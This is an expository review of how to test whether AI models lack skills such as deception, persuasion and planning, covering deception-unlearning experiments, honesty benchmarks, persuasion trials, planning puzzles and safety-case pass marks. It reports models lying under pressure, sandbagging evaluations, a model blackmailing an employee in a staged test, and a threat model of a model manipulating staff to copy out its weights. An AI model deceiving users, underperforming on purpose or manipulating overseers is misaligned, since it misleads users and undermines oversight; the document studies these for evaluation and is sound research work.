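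Perfect filtering would also be weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than that it lacks a fact. A model can't know the founding year of an organisation if the developer deletes every document from which it could learn or infer the year, but a model that has never read about a lie could still work out how to deceive from what it knows about people. Roger similarly expects models to rediscover persuasion strategies. A developer who filtered the data would therefore still have to test the model.

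### Unlearning deception

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026) is the most direct attempt to remove one of the behaviours that safety claims are about. It used two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. The paper counted a statement as deceptive if the model itself did not hold it to be true.

To find such statements, the researchers asked each model the same question in two settings. In one example, they asked in a neutral setting which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, and R1 correctly answered Darwin. In the other setting, they instructed the model that its most important objective was to agree with the user, and the user suggested Sydney. R1 replied that Sydney was absolutely correct. In a smaller group of examples, they gave the model a role, such as a public relations officer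 for a drug company, and asked about something embarrassing. They kept the cases in which the model was truthful in the neutral setting and deceptive under pressure, and trained on 500 of them per model.

The researchers compared several ways of removing the behaviour. Negative preference optimisation makes the deceptive answers less likely without specifying what should replace them. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to respond under pressure as it did in the neutral setting. Their own method, PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training), uses the same honest answers but adds a few sentences to the model's reasoning, in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer truthfully anyway. PACT also trains the model to follow harmless instructions, such as playing a character, using a set format or keeping a secret.

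The table shows how often each model was deceptive on new questions, as judged by another language model, and how many of 30 secrets each model kept when instructed to.

| Method | Deception, R1 | Deception, QwQ | Secrets kept, R1 | Secrets kept, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
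| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

After PACT, both models were about as accurate under pressure as in the neutral setting. R1's accuracy was 49.2% in both settings, whereas before the training it was 6.7% under pressure. Nearly all the new questions involved agreeing with a user's mistake, so the headline rates are weak evidence about other kinds of deception.

The researchers tested how far the change spread in models treated with counterfactual distillation, which trains towards the same answers. The treatment roughly halved the rate at which models lied about facts while playing a role, from 44% to 21% for QwQ and from 35% to 18% for R1. In a simulated trading job, some treated models made fewer illegal trades, but none became less likely to conceal an illegal trade after making one. A developer who looked only at the first test could have reported that deception was almost gone.

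#### Did the training remove deception?

The researchers retrained the models on ten deceptive answers, each to a different question that neither the unlearning nor the test had used. They measured the result with a program that flags any answer that asserts the user's false claim. The program is less strict than the judge, so its figures are somewhat higher.

| Model and retraining | R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
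| PACT, before retraining | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| PACT, ten pairs from unseen questions | 77.7% | 71.8% |
| PACT, ten pairs used in the unlearning | 78.6% | 59.3% |
| Untreated model, the same ten pairs, only on questions where it had resisted | 31% | 44% |

Ten examples were enough to bring deception back to at least its original level, which was 63.1% for R1 and 71.1% for QwQ by this measure. Counterfactual distillation resisted retraining no better, with deception at 80.6% and 78.8% after training on pairs from unseen questions. (The 3% and 88% mentioned earlier are for a version of QwQ with these changes merged into its weights, retrained on pairs used in the unlearning.) A hundred steps of training on honest answers brought back hardly any deception in the models tested.

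Ten examples of agreeing with a mistaken user might teach any model to do so, and the last row of the table is a check on this. The untreated models had already resisted the user on some questions. After retraining on the ten pairs, R1 gave in on 31% of those questions and QwQ on 44%. These figures belong beside the third row, because both used pairs from the unlearning data. The gap is large for R1 and fairly small for QwQ. (Seven of QwQ's ten pairs were of the role-playing kind, which may be why they had less effect. With ten pairs about agreeing with the user, the PACT version of QwQ reached 75.1%.)

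The comparison has two weaknesses that bias it in opposite directions. The PACT figures cover all the test questions, while the control figures cover only those on which the untreated model had resisted, where deception was probably hardest to induce. This difference exaggerates the gap. However, the untreated models already deceived users on most questions. A model that had never learned to deceive might have learned less from ten examples, which would make the real gap larger.

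Much of the deceptive behaviour probably survived the unlearning, at least in R1. Evidence from inside the models supports this, because after counterfactual distillation, probes could still detect from a model's internal activity whether it was under pressure, with 93–99% accuracy. The main change was a shift in the later layers, which a few steps of retraining could cancel.

The researchers made the removal more durable by simulating the attack during unlearning. When they added this to counterfactual distillation, the rate of flagged deception after an attack with ten pairs from unseen questions was only 9.7% for R1 and 3.7% for QwQ. With twenty-five pairs, QwQ's rate returned to 67.4%. Simulating the attack also made the models worse at following instructions, so developers may have to choose between durable removal and a useful model.

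#### Removing a tendency and keeping the ability

The researchers deliberately kept the model's ability to deceive, so the study could not have shown that a model lacks it. They wanted a model that stops misleading users but can still bluff in a game, write dialogue for a liar or keep quiet about a surprise party. Without any training, an instruction never to affirm a false claim lowered deception to 18.3% in R1 and 7.6% in QwQ. The rates of 2.5% and 1.0% after PACT are therefore evidence only of what the models tend to do under one kind of pressure.

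Counterfactual distillation shows how easily removing even a tendency can damage something useful. After the training, two models that had kept 28 and 27 of 30 secrets kept only 2 each. The training seems to have made them worse at using their instructions, rather than damaging an ability needed both to keep secrets and to deceive users. When they failed to keep a secret, they often answered as if they had never read the instructions, listing the secret among several possibilities. They also became worse at following ordinary instructions, such as never to use commas. Yet they still performed nearly all of 50 other tasks that called for pretence, such as bluffing at poker or inventing an alibi for a murderer in a party game.

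The training had taught the models to ignore their instructions, because the honest answers they learned from came from a setting without any pressure. The instructions contained both the pressure and the secrets, so the models ignored both. This is a form of entanglement, but developers can avoid it, and PACT largely did. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely moved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage. Another method failed in a worse way, bringing judged deception to 0% in both models by making them produce gibberish whenever they were under pressure, and their scores on the standard tests still did not fall.

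Removing the ability to deceive would be a harder version of the problem. PACT protected secret-keeping by training on examples of a model withholding what it knows and steering the conversation away from it. To remove the ability to deceive, a developer would probably have to leave out such examples and accept a model that can't keep a secret.

### Damage to reasoning

Reasoning can suffer even when the target is a set of facts. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, removed hazardous biology from two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used RMU, then measured average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one of hard science questions:

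| Method | 8-billion-weight model | 14-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| RMU extended to the written reasoning | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| The same, with mathematical reasoning added to the training | 52.6% | 63.0% |

The researchers extended RMU to the written reasoning because the ordinary version had left hazardous information there. After ordinary RMU, both models answered only about 31% of the hazardous questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options. But the written reasoning still contained relevant information for 20% of the questions in the smaller model and 31% in the larger one, which a tester who checked only the final answers would have missed.

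The extended method removed nearly all of this information and, in the smaller model, all of the measured reasoning ability. Removing the information did not require losing that ability, since the facts were about biology and the reasoning tests were mostly about mathematics. The unlearning had disturbed the model's activity while it reasoned about biology, and this spread to its reasoning in general. Wang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by also training the models to keep their original activity on worked mathematics solutions. They did not test whether retraining would bring the hazardous information back.

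The repair was possible because the developer wanted to remove some knowledge and keep the reasoning. A developer who wanted to remove planning could not use it, because the worked solutions used in the repair show how to set intermediate goals, try an approach and change course when it fails. Training on them would also preserve much of the ability to plan.

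## Testing persuasion, deception and planning with open-ended tasks

Someone eventually has to test for a skill by asking the model to use it, whether the developer has tried to remove the skill or believes it never formed. The test for a diffuse skill is usually an open-ended task, such as talking a stranger out of a political opinion, which a model can do well in many ways.

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an open-ended task has no answer key, no score that guessing alone would produce and no short list of ways to succeed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) divides manipulation into changing a person's incentives, persuading them and deceiving them. Each category covers several methods, and together they range from bribery and blackmail to leaving out an inconvenient fact. A model that failed with every method a tester thought of might still succeed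 with another.

A control group can partly replace the missing chance score. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 203 people who believed a conspiracy theory chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in the theory fell by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 14.6 points among people whose AI argued against the theory. The control group shows what happens when nobody tries to persuade, but only for one kind of listener and one way of measuring the result. A model that does no better than the control may still be able to persuade, because the topic may have been a poor choice, the listener may have stopped reading, the software may have cut the messages short, or the questionnaire may have missed the change.

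### Persuasion trials

The design of a persuasion trial can greatly change its result. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

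A developer who had run only the covert part could have reported that the chatbot had almost no ability to persuade. But people may seldom have brought up the policy, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue openly. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The eight-week trial supports that conclusion about ordinary use, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot lacks the skill, because the chatbot did persuade people in the open conversation.

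The same caution applies to evidence gathered outside trials. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that models beat expert humans at persuasion in studies, but that there is no evidence of this in the world at large. Political campaigns may have used the models badly or struggled to get voters to talk to the models.

The best evidence on how persuasive models can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports a set of trials with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with an AI or a human trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

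| Human persuaders | Change in opinion against control | How much further the AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The human debaters had good reason to try, since they chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1 (calculated slightly differently from the table).

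Shortening the AI's messages and slowing it down did close the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. A tester who had capped message length for a practical reason, such as cost, would have underestimated the model's persuasiveness by almost a third.

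The result also depends on when the tester measures it and what counts as success. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A survey taken only at that point would have suggested that champion debaters can't persuade anyone. In another of these trials, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures political behaviour as well as opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on the two can be uncorrelated. A model that does badly at changing opinions might therefore still be good at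 getting people to sign a petition.

#### Prompts and further training

An earlier set of experiments shows how much a model's persuasion score depends on elicitation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A simple prompt telling the model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points. A prompt telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own experiences as canvassers do, did worse than the simple prompt, though a tester with a background in psychology might well have chosen one of them.

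Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but only one of the two methods worked on the open models. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. For the other method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The model under test then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised a small Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

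In the auditing game, training on one good demonstration restored hidden skills in both sandbagging models. Here, thousands of good demonstrations had almost no effect, and a tester who stopped there would have missed a third of what the small model could do. Choosing one reply out of 12 adds at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of information, which comes to about 25 bits over a seven-turn conversation. That is too little information to specify an argument, so the model must already have been able to write the better replies. But knowing which argument to use is part of persuasion, and GPT-4o supplied that part.

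A model can also score low because it refuses the task. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to argue for a conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Yet GPT-5.2 can change people's beliefs, since it produced the 14.6-point fall in *Just the Facts* when instructed to argue against such theories.

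### Whether a knowledgeable model can lack persuasion

These results suggest that models persuade largely by supplying information. In the 2025 experiments, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. In the 2026 trials, limiting the AI to human speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89). These are correlations. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one suits the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

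Costello and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Instructions to the AI | Fall in belief in the conspiracy theory |
|---|---|
| Persuade, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform the person, without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade, but keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

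Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The other differences could be chance, since each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so. Still, a model told only to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them. If that holds more widely, a developer can't remove this kind of persuasion without removing the ability to explain why something is false.

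Information doesn't always change minds, however. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models moved people's political views when told to argue for a side, but ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect. This is compatible with *Just the Facts*, where the informative model still gave people facts and counterarguments against a belief they had just described. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade. The safest reading is that relevant evidence against a particular belief persuades people whether or not the model is told to persuade them.

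Removing what a model knows may not make it unpersuasive, because claims don't have to be true to persuade. The model could fill gaps in its knowledge with invented claims. In the 2026 trials, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it.

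A model that knows a great deal and can hold a conversation almost certainly has some persuasive ability, at least on questions where evidence matters to people. A developer might reasonably make a narrower claim, for example that a model can't win a lonely person's trust over several months and then exploit it. Trials of fourteen-minute conversations about policy provide very little evidence about whether such a claim is true.

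### Telling a lie from a mistake

A test of deception has to establish what the model believes, because a false statement may be an honest error. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as that the poverty rate in the United States was 11.4% in 2020.

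The tester first gives the model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a different figure. Separately, the tester asks about the same proposition three times in a neutral way, and adds two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. Another language model extracts the figure or the yes-or-no answer from each response, and a program compares them. A model that gives 11.4% in the neutral setting and 5% in the press statement has lied, but one that gives the same wrong figure, such as 9%, in both settings has not. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model has no belief to contradict, so the benchmark doesn't count a lie. The study of unlearned deception in the previous section used the same kind of comparison.

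Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power scored higher on knowledge but, if anything, lower on honesty. When people checked 150 cases by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring in 86.4% of them. That level of agreement is good enough for ranking models that lie this often, but it would be a problem for a developer trying to show that a model never lies.

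MASK measures a model's tendency to lie, as Ren and colleagues intend. A model that never lied in the 1,500 examples could still be skilled at lying. It might have little tendency to lie, or it might have been trained to evade awkward questions, which MASK doesn't count as lying. The benchmark also leaves out misleading omissions and doesn't test whether anyone would believe the lies. A model that wrote an absurd figure into a press statement would score the same as one that chose a plausible figure and invented a source for it, although only the second shows much skill at deceiving.

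#### Ratings from games

Social deduction games test whether a model's lies work. In *Among Us*, one or two players are secretly impostors who try to eliminate the rest, and after each killing the players discuss who did it and vote someone out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play the game and rated each model's results as an impostor with a "Deception Elo".

Elo ratings come from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A beats B is

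P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,000 about 91% of the time. But the formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions the same, so no rating means "cannot deceive". The lowest-rated model in a tournament might still fool most people.

A tester could set a baseline for the scale by entering an impostor that never speaks or speaks at random. It would still win some games, because the other players sometimes vote out the wrong player. A model that won no more often would have gained nothing from lying in that game. But it might have lost because it forgot which room it was in, and a model that did better might have won by killing quickly instead of lying well.

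### When a test exaggerates a skill

Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers can also credit a model with an ability it lacks. They compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, the videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

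They find similar weaknesses in well-known reports about AI. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 describes the model deceiving a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and also operated the browser, because the model couldn't. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included any unexpected move, which might just have been a bad one. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

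These criticisms matter less when the claim being tested is that a model lacks a skill. A leading set-up may be good evidence of what a model can do, even though it is poor evidence of what the model tends to do. If a model writes a competent blackmail letter after researchers have removed every alternative, it has the ability to write one. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can deceive when instructed to. A tester trying to show that a model can't deceive should therefore freely give it a motive to do so.

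If testers supply the steps, however, a developer could wrongly conclude that a model can plan a deception when it can only carry out one that someone else has planned. Nim's trainers showed him the signs he was meant to produce, and the researcher who suggested TaskRabbit supplied an important part of the plan. Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out prompts containing a French–English dictionary for the same reason.

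### Planning puzzles

Puzzles seem to avoid many of these difficulties, because a program can check every move and the tester can make them harder one step at a time. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles to compare models that write out long reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with versions that don't.

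In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy versions, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write much more.

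Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of these failures came from the test. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within about 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would get the whole list right if it got one move in a thousand wrong on average.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
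|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With 13 or more disks, the list wouldn't fit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly. This shows that they knew the procedure, but not that they had worked it out themselves, since the program appears in many textbooks.

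River Crossing had a worse flaw. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the researchers included such cases and marked the models as failing them. A model that recognised the puzzle as impossible would have received the same score as one that had no idea what to do.

Some of the original findings held up. The models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at around ten disks, where the list of moves needs only a fraction of the token limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their model still had trouble at about eight disks, even when it could solve the puzzle in stages. The River Crossing result reversed once they used only solvable versions, with the model managing more than 100 pairs. With a large enough boat, the same short routine works for any number of pairs,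 so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much planning the puzzle takes.

The surviving failures probably don't concern planning, though. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed at about the same point. A model that has the procedure only has to carry out hundreds of steps without error, which is a separate skill from planning and one that software can support. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave a small model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The system completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

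The puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 do not show what models can do at the end of 2026. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own was doubling every seven months. At that rate, that length would have grown about sixfold in the 18 months after *The Illusion of Thinking*. The dispute remains useful mainly because two ordinary design faults, a limit on output and an impossible question, produced scores of zero that looked like missing ability.

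### Making a failure more informative

The simplest protection against such faults is a positive control, meaning a system known to have the skill, which takes the same test. A basic search program would have shown that the larger River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In the persuasion trials, the elite debaters were the positive control. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, which showed that these listeners could be persuaded on these topics, so a model that moved nobody under the same conditions would probably have been a poor persuader. The survey some months later had no successful control, because the humans failed it too.

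The control has to be strong. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements and found the models more persuasive. But campaign advertisements move very few people. One estimate, cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, is that they shift vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. If a test can barely detect the control, a model could fail it and still be far more persuasive than an advertisement.

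Whether a test can detect an effect depends largely on the number of people. For a comparison of two equal groups with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8σ / d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. With σ at 25 points, which is typical of a 100-point opinion scale, a 10-point effect needs 98 people in each group and a 1-point effect needs 9,800. Researchers can reduce these numbers by taking account of what people thought beforehand. Even so, a trial with a hundred people per group that finds nothing hasn't ruled out an effect of 5 points, which is more than ordinary people achieved in the British trials.

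The listeners need room to change their minds and a reason to pay attention. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those already fairly favourable. For deception, the equivalent is an opponent who stands to lose something by being fooled, because a careless opponent makes the test easier. A tester who wants to show inability should also include easy listeners and opponents, since a model would find them first.

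Tasks should vary too. The AI's advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten British policies, so a test using only one policy could have produced either figure. The model should also have whatever would help it in real use, including long messages, the ability to run programs, and a second model to choose among its drafts. Each of these turned a weak result into a strong one in at least one of the experiments above.

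Testing component skills can help explain why a model fails a task. For example, giving the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi suggested that their problem was carrying out the steps. Dassanayake and colleagues go further and propose that a developer could show that a model cannot manipulate people by showing that it lacks something manipulation requires. Their candidates are the model's awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want).

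A model that lacks a necessary component of a skill can't have the whole skill, but it is hard to be sure that a component is necessary. Theory of mind may not be necessary for persuasion, for example. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, and a model with a weak grasp of the individual listener could still have persuaded people with a long list of facts. Strategic planning and theory of mind are also diffuse skills, so a developer who relies on their absence has to show it with the same kind of open-ended tests.

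A positive control also doesn't deal with sandbagging. Debaters competing for £1,000 show that a skilled persuader can succeed at the task, but a skilled model that is holding back would still fail it.

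## Choosing a pass mark for a claim of inability

Even a careful test produces only a score, so the developer must decide how low that score has to be before saying that the model lacks the skill. This threshold is the pass mark, and the developer should choose it before testing begins.

On a test of factual knowledge, guessing provides a natural pass mark. A model that doesn't know the answers to four-option questions will get about 25% right, so the developer only has to decide how much luck to allow for. Such a model would score above 32% about one time in twenty on a test of 100 questions, and above 27.2% equally often on a test of 1,000. If the developer sets the pass mark there, passing means that the model does no better than one that knows nothing.

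A diffuse skill has no natural pass mark. A persuasion trial has a control group, but a useful model will nearly always do better than the control, because a model that can explain things will change some people's minds. The pass mark therefore has to be above the control group's result. Passing then means only that the model has less than a certain amount of the skill, and nothing about persuasion itself determines what that amount should be.

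### Alternatives to the guessing rate

A developer could use human performance as the pass mark, but the result would depend on which people it chose. A model that moved opinion by 6 points in the British persuasion trials would have done better than the ordinary participants but worse than the professional canvassers. A human pass mark also ignores scale. A canvasser can talk to perhaps a few dozen people in a day, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a model slightly worse than a canvasser could still change far more minds.

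Another approach is to work backwards from the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyber attacks. It starts from a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model passes if its help does not raise that person's performance to the level of the next most skilled kind of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice. Ideally, researchers measure what each kind of attacker can do by giving people at that level the same tasks, with only internet search to help.

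There are no similar agreed levels for persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of manipulation at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. But it gives no figure for "substantially" and labels the level exploratory. Any figure would also depend on circumstances outside the model. Suppose one candidate leads an election by 1 percentage point, and the trailing campaign can get one voter in ten to talk to its chatbot. To reverse the result, the chatbot would have to switch just over 5% of the voters it reached. If it reached half of all voters, just over 1% would be enough, so a model that passed in the first case could fail in the second.

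Developers can also test something easier than the harmful act. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least demanding scenarios that could cause unacceptable harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing components of manipulation, such as strategic planning, and setting a pass mark for each. They consider this weaker than testing manipulation directly, since it assumes that the list of components covers every way to carry out an attack. Strength in one component can also make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The developer still has to decide how badly a model must plan to count as unable to plan.

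Whichever comparison the developer uses, the pass mark needs a margin, because people will find better ways to use the model after the test. Google DeepMind calls its version an alert threshold. It is meant to give a warning when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The size of the margin depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, as the research organisation METR estimated in 2025, then over t months it grows by a factor of

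2^(t/7)

This is about 1.5 for four months and 3.3 for a year. A developer worried about models completing eight-hour tasks who tested once a year would have to set the pass mark at about two and a half hours.

Persuasion has no comparable growth rate, and better software can eliminate a safety margin at once. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, having a second model choose among drafts raised a small model's persuasive effect by about half. Google DeepMind allows itself to move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if its staff judge that the model is still far from the dangerous level. That may be sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the pass mark.

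### How many failures are enough

Suppose a tester measures persuasion by whether listeners agree to sign a petition, and the model fails in all 60 trials. Its true success rate may still be above zero. The formula for miss rates in the hidden-skill experiments, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the 95% upper bound on this rate, which is the highest success rate that would produce n failures in a row at least 5% of the time. For 60 trials, the bound is about 5% per attempt. Anyone using the model for harm can try again, and at 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%.

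More generally, after n trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in k real attempts could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Trials without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To hold the chance to 1%, the tester needs about 300 failed trials for every real attempt, or about 30,000 for 100 attempts. A single success during testing would raise that to about 47,000. A program can run and score this many trials of hacking challenges, but each persuasion trial is a conversation with a person, and even the British trials had fewer than 20,000 conversations.

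Dassanayake and colleagues' example of a pass mark for manipulation is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet it, the model must fail about 4,600 times in a row on each task. A set of 20 tasks would need about 92,000 conversations, more than the number of people in the largest persuasion study described earlier. A model with a 0.1% success rate would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

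These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which someone might use the model. If a tester runs 3,000 attempts at each of ten tasks, the sample has 30,000 attempts but only ten tasks. A model that could do 26% of all tasks of that kind would still have a 5% chance of being unable to do any of those ten. The bound also applies only to the prompts, tools and training that the tester used. Running 30,000 trials instead of 60 does not rule out that the model is holding back, because such a model could deliberately fail them all.

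Most persuasion trials measure an average change of opinion instead of counting successes. The pass mark is then a number of points, and the tester has to show that the true effect is below it. With n people in each of two groups and no observed difference between them, the 95% upper bound on the effect is

1.645 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 25 points, it takes about 3,400 people per group to bring the bound below 1 point. A large research team could manage that, but an average can hide a strong effect on a few people. If a model moved 2% of its listeners by 40 points and the rest not at all, its average effect would be only 0.8 points.

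### Two templates for an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, based on the claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about cyber attacks. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote one about a model that manipulates its developer's employees, for instance to get them to copy its weights to an outside computer.

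Both templates divide a broad claim into narrower ones until a test can support each of them. They also discuss what safety engineers call defeaters, reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

| | Cyber attacks (2024) | Manipulation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Hacking challenges that a program can score | Trials with human participants, plus tests of component skills |
| Pass mark | A non-expert using the model stays below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | For example, 99% confidence of a success rate below 0.1% on each task |
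| Elicitation | Matched to the attacker, up to the best known prompts, tools and fine-tuning | A version without refusal training, further training to manipulate, or jailbreaks |
| Possible defeaters | Attackers have better training data; evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly on; others keep their improvements secret | The model sandbags; the list of components is incomplete; new tools or training improve the model after release |

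Goemans and colleagues also say that, for the most capable attackers, elicitation should continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work on the prompts, software and fine-tuning brings little improvement. This rule is practical, but progress may stall only because the evaluators are using the wrong method. For example, fine-tuning failed on a password-locked model that a few worked examples unlocked.

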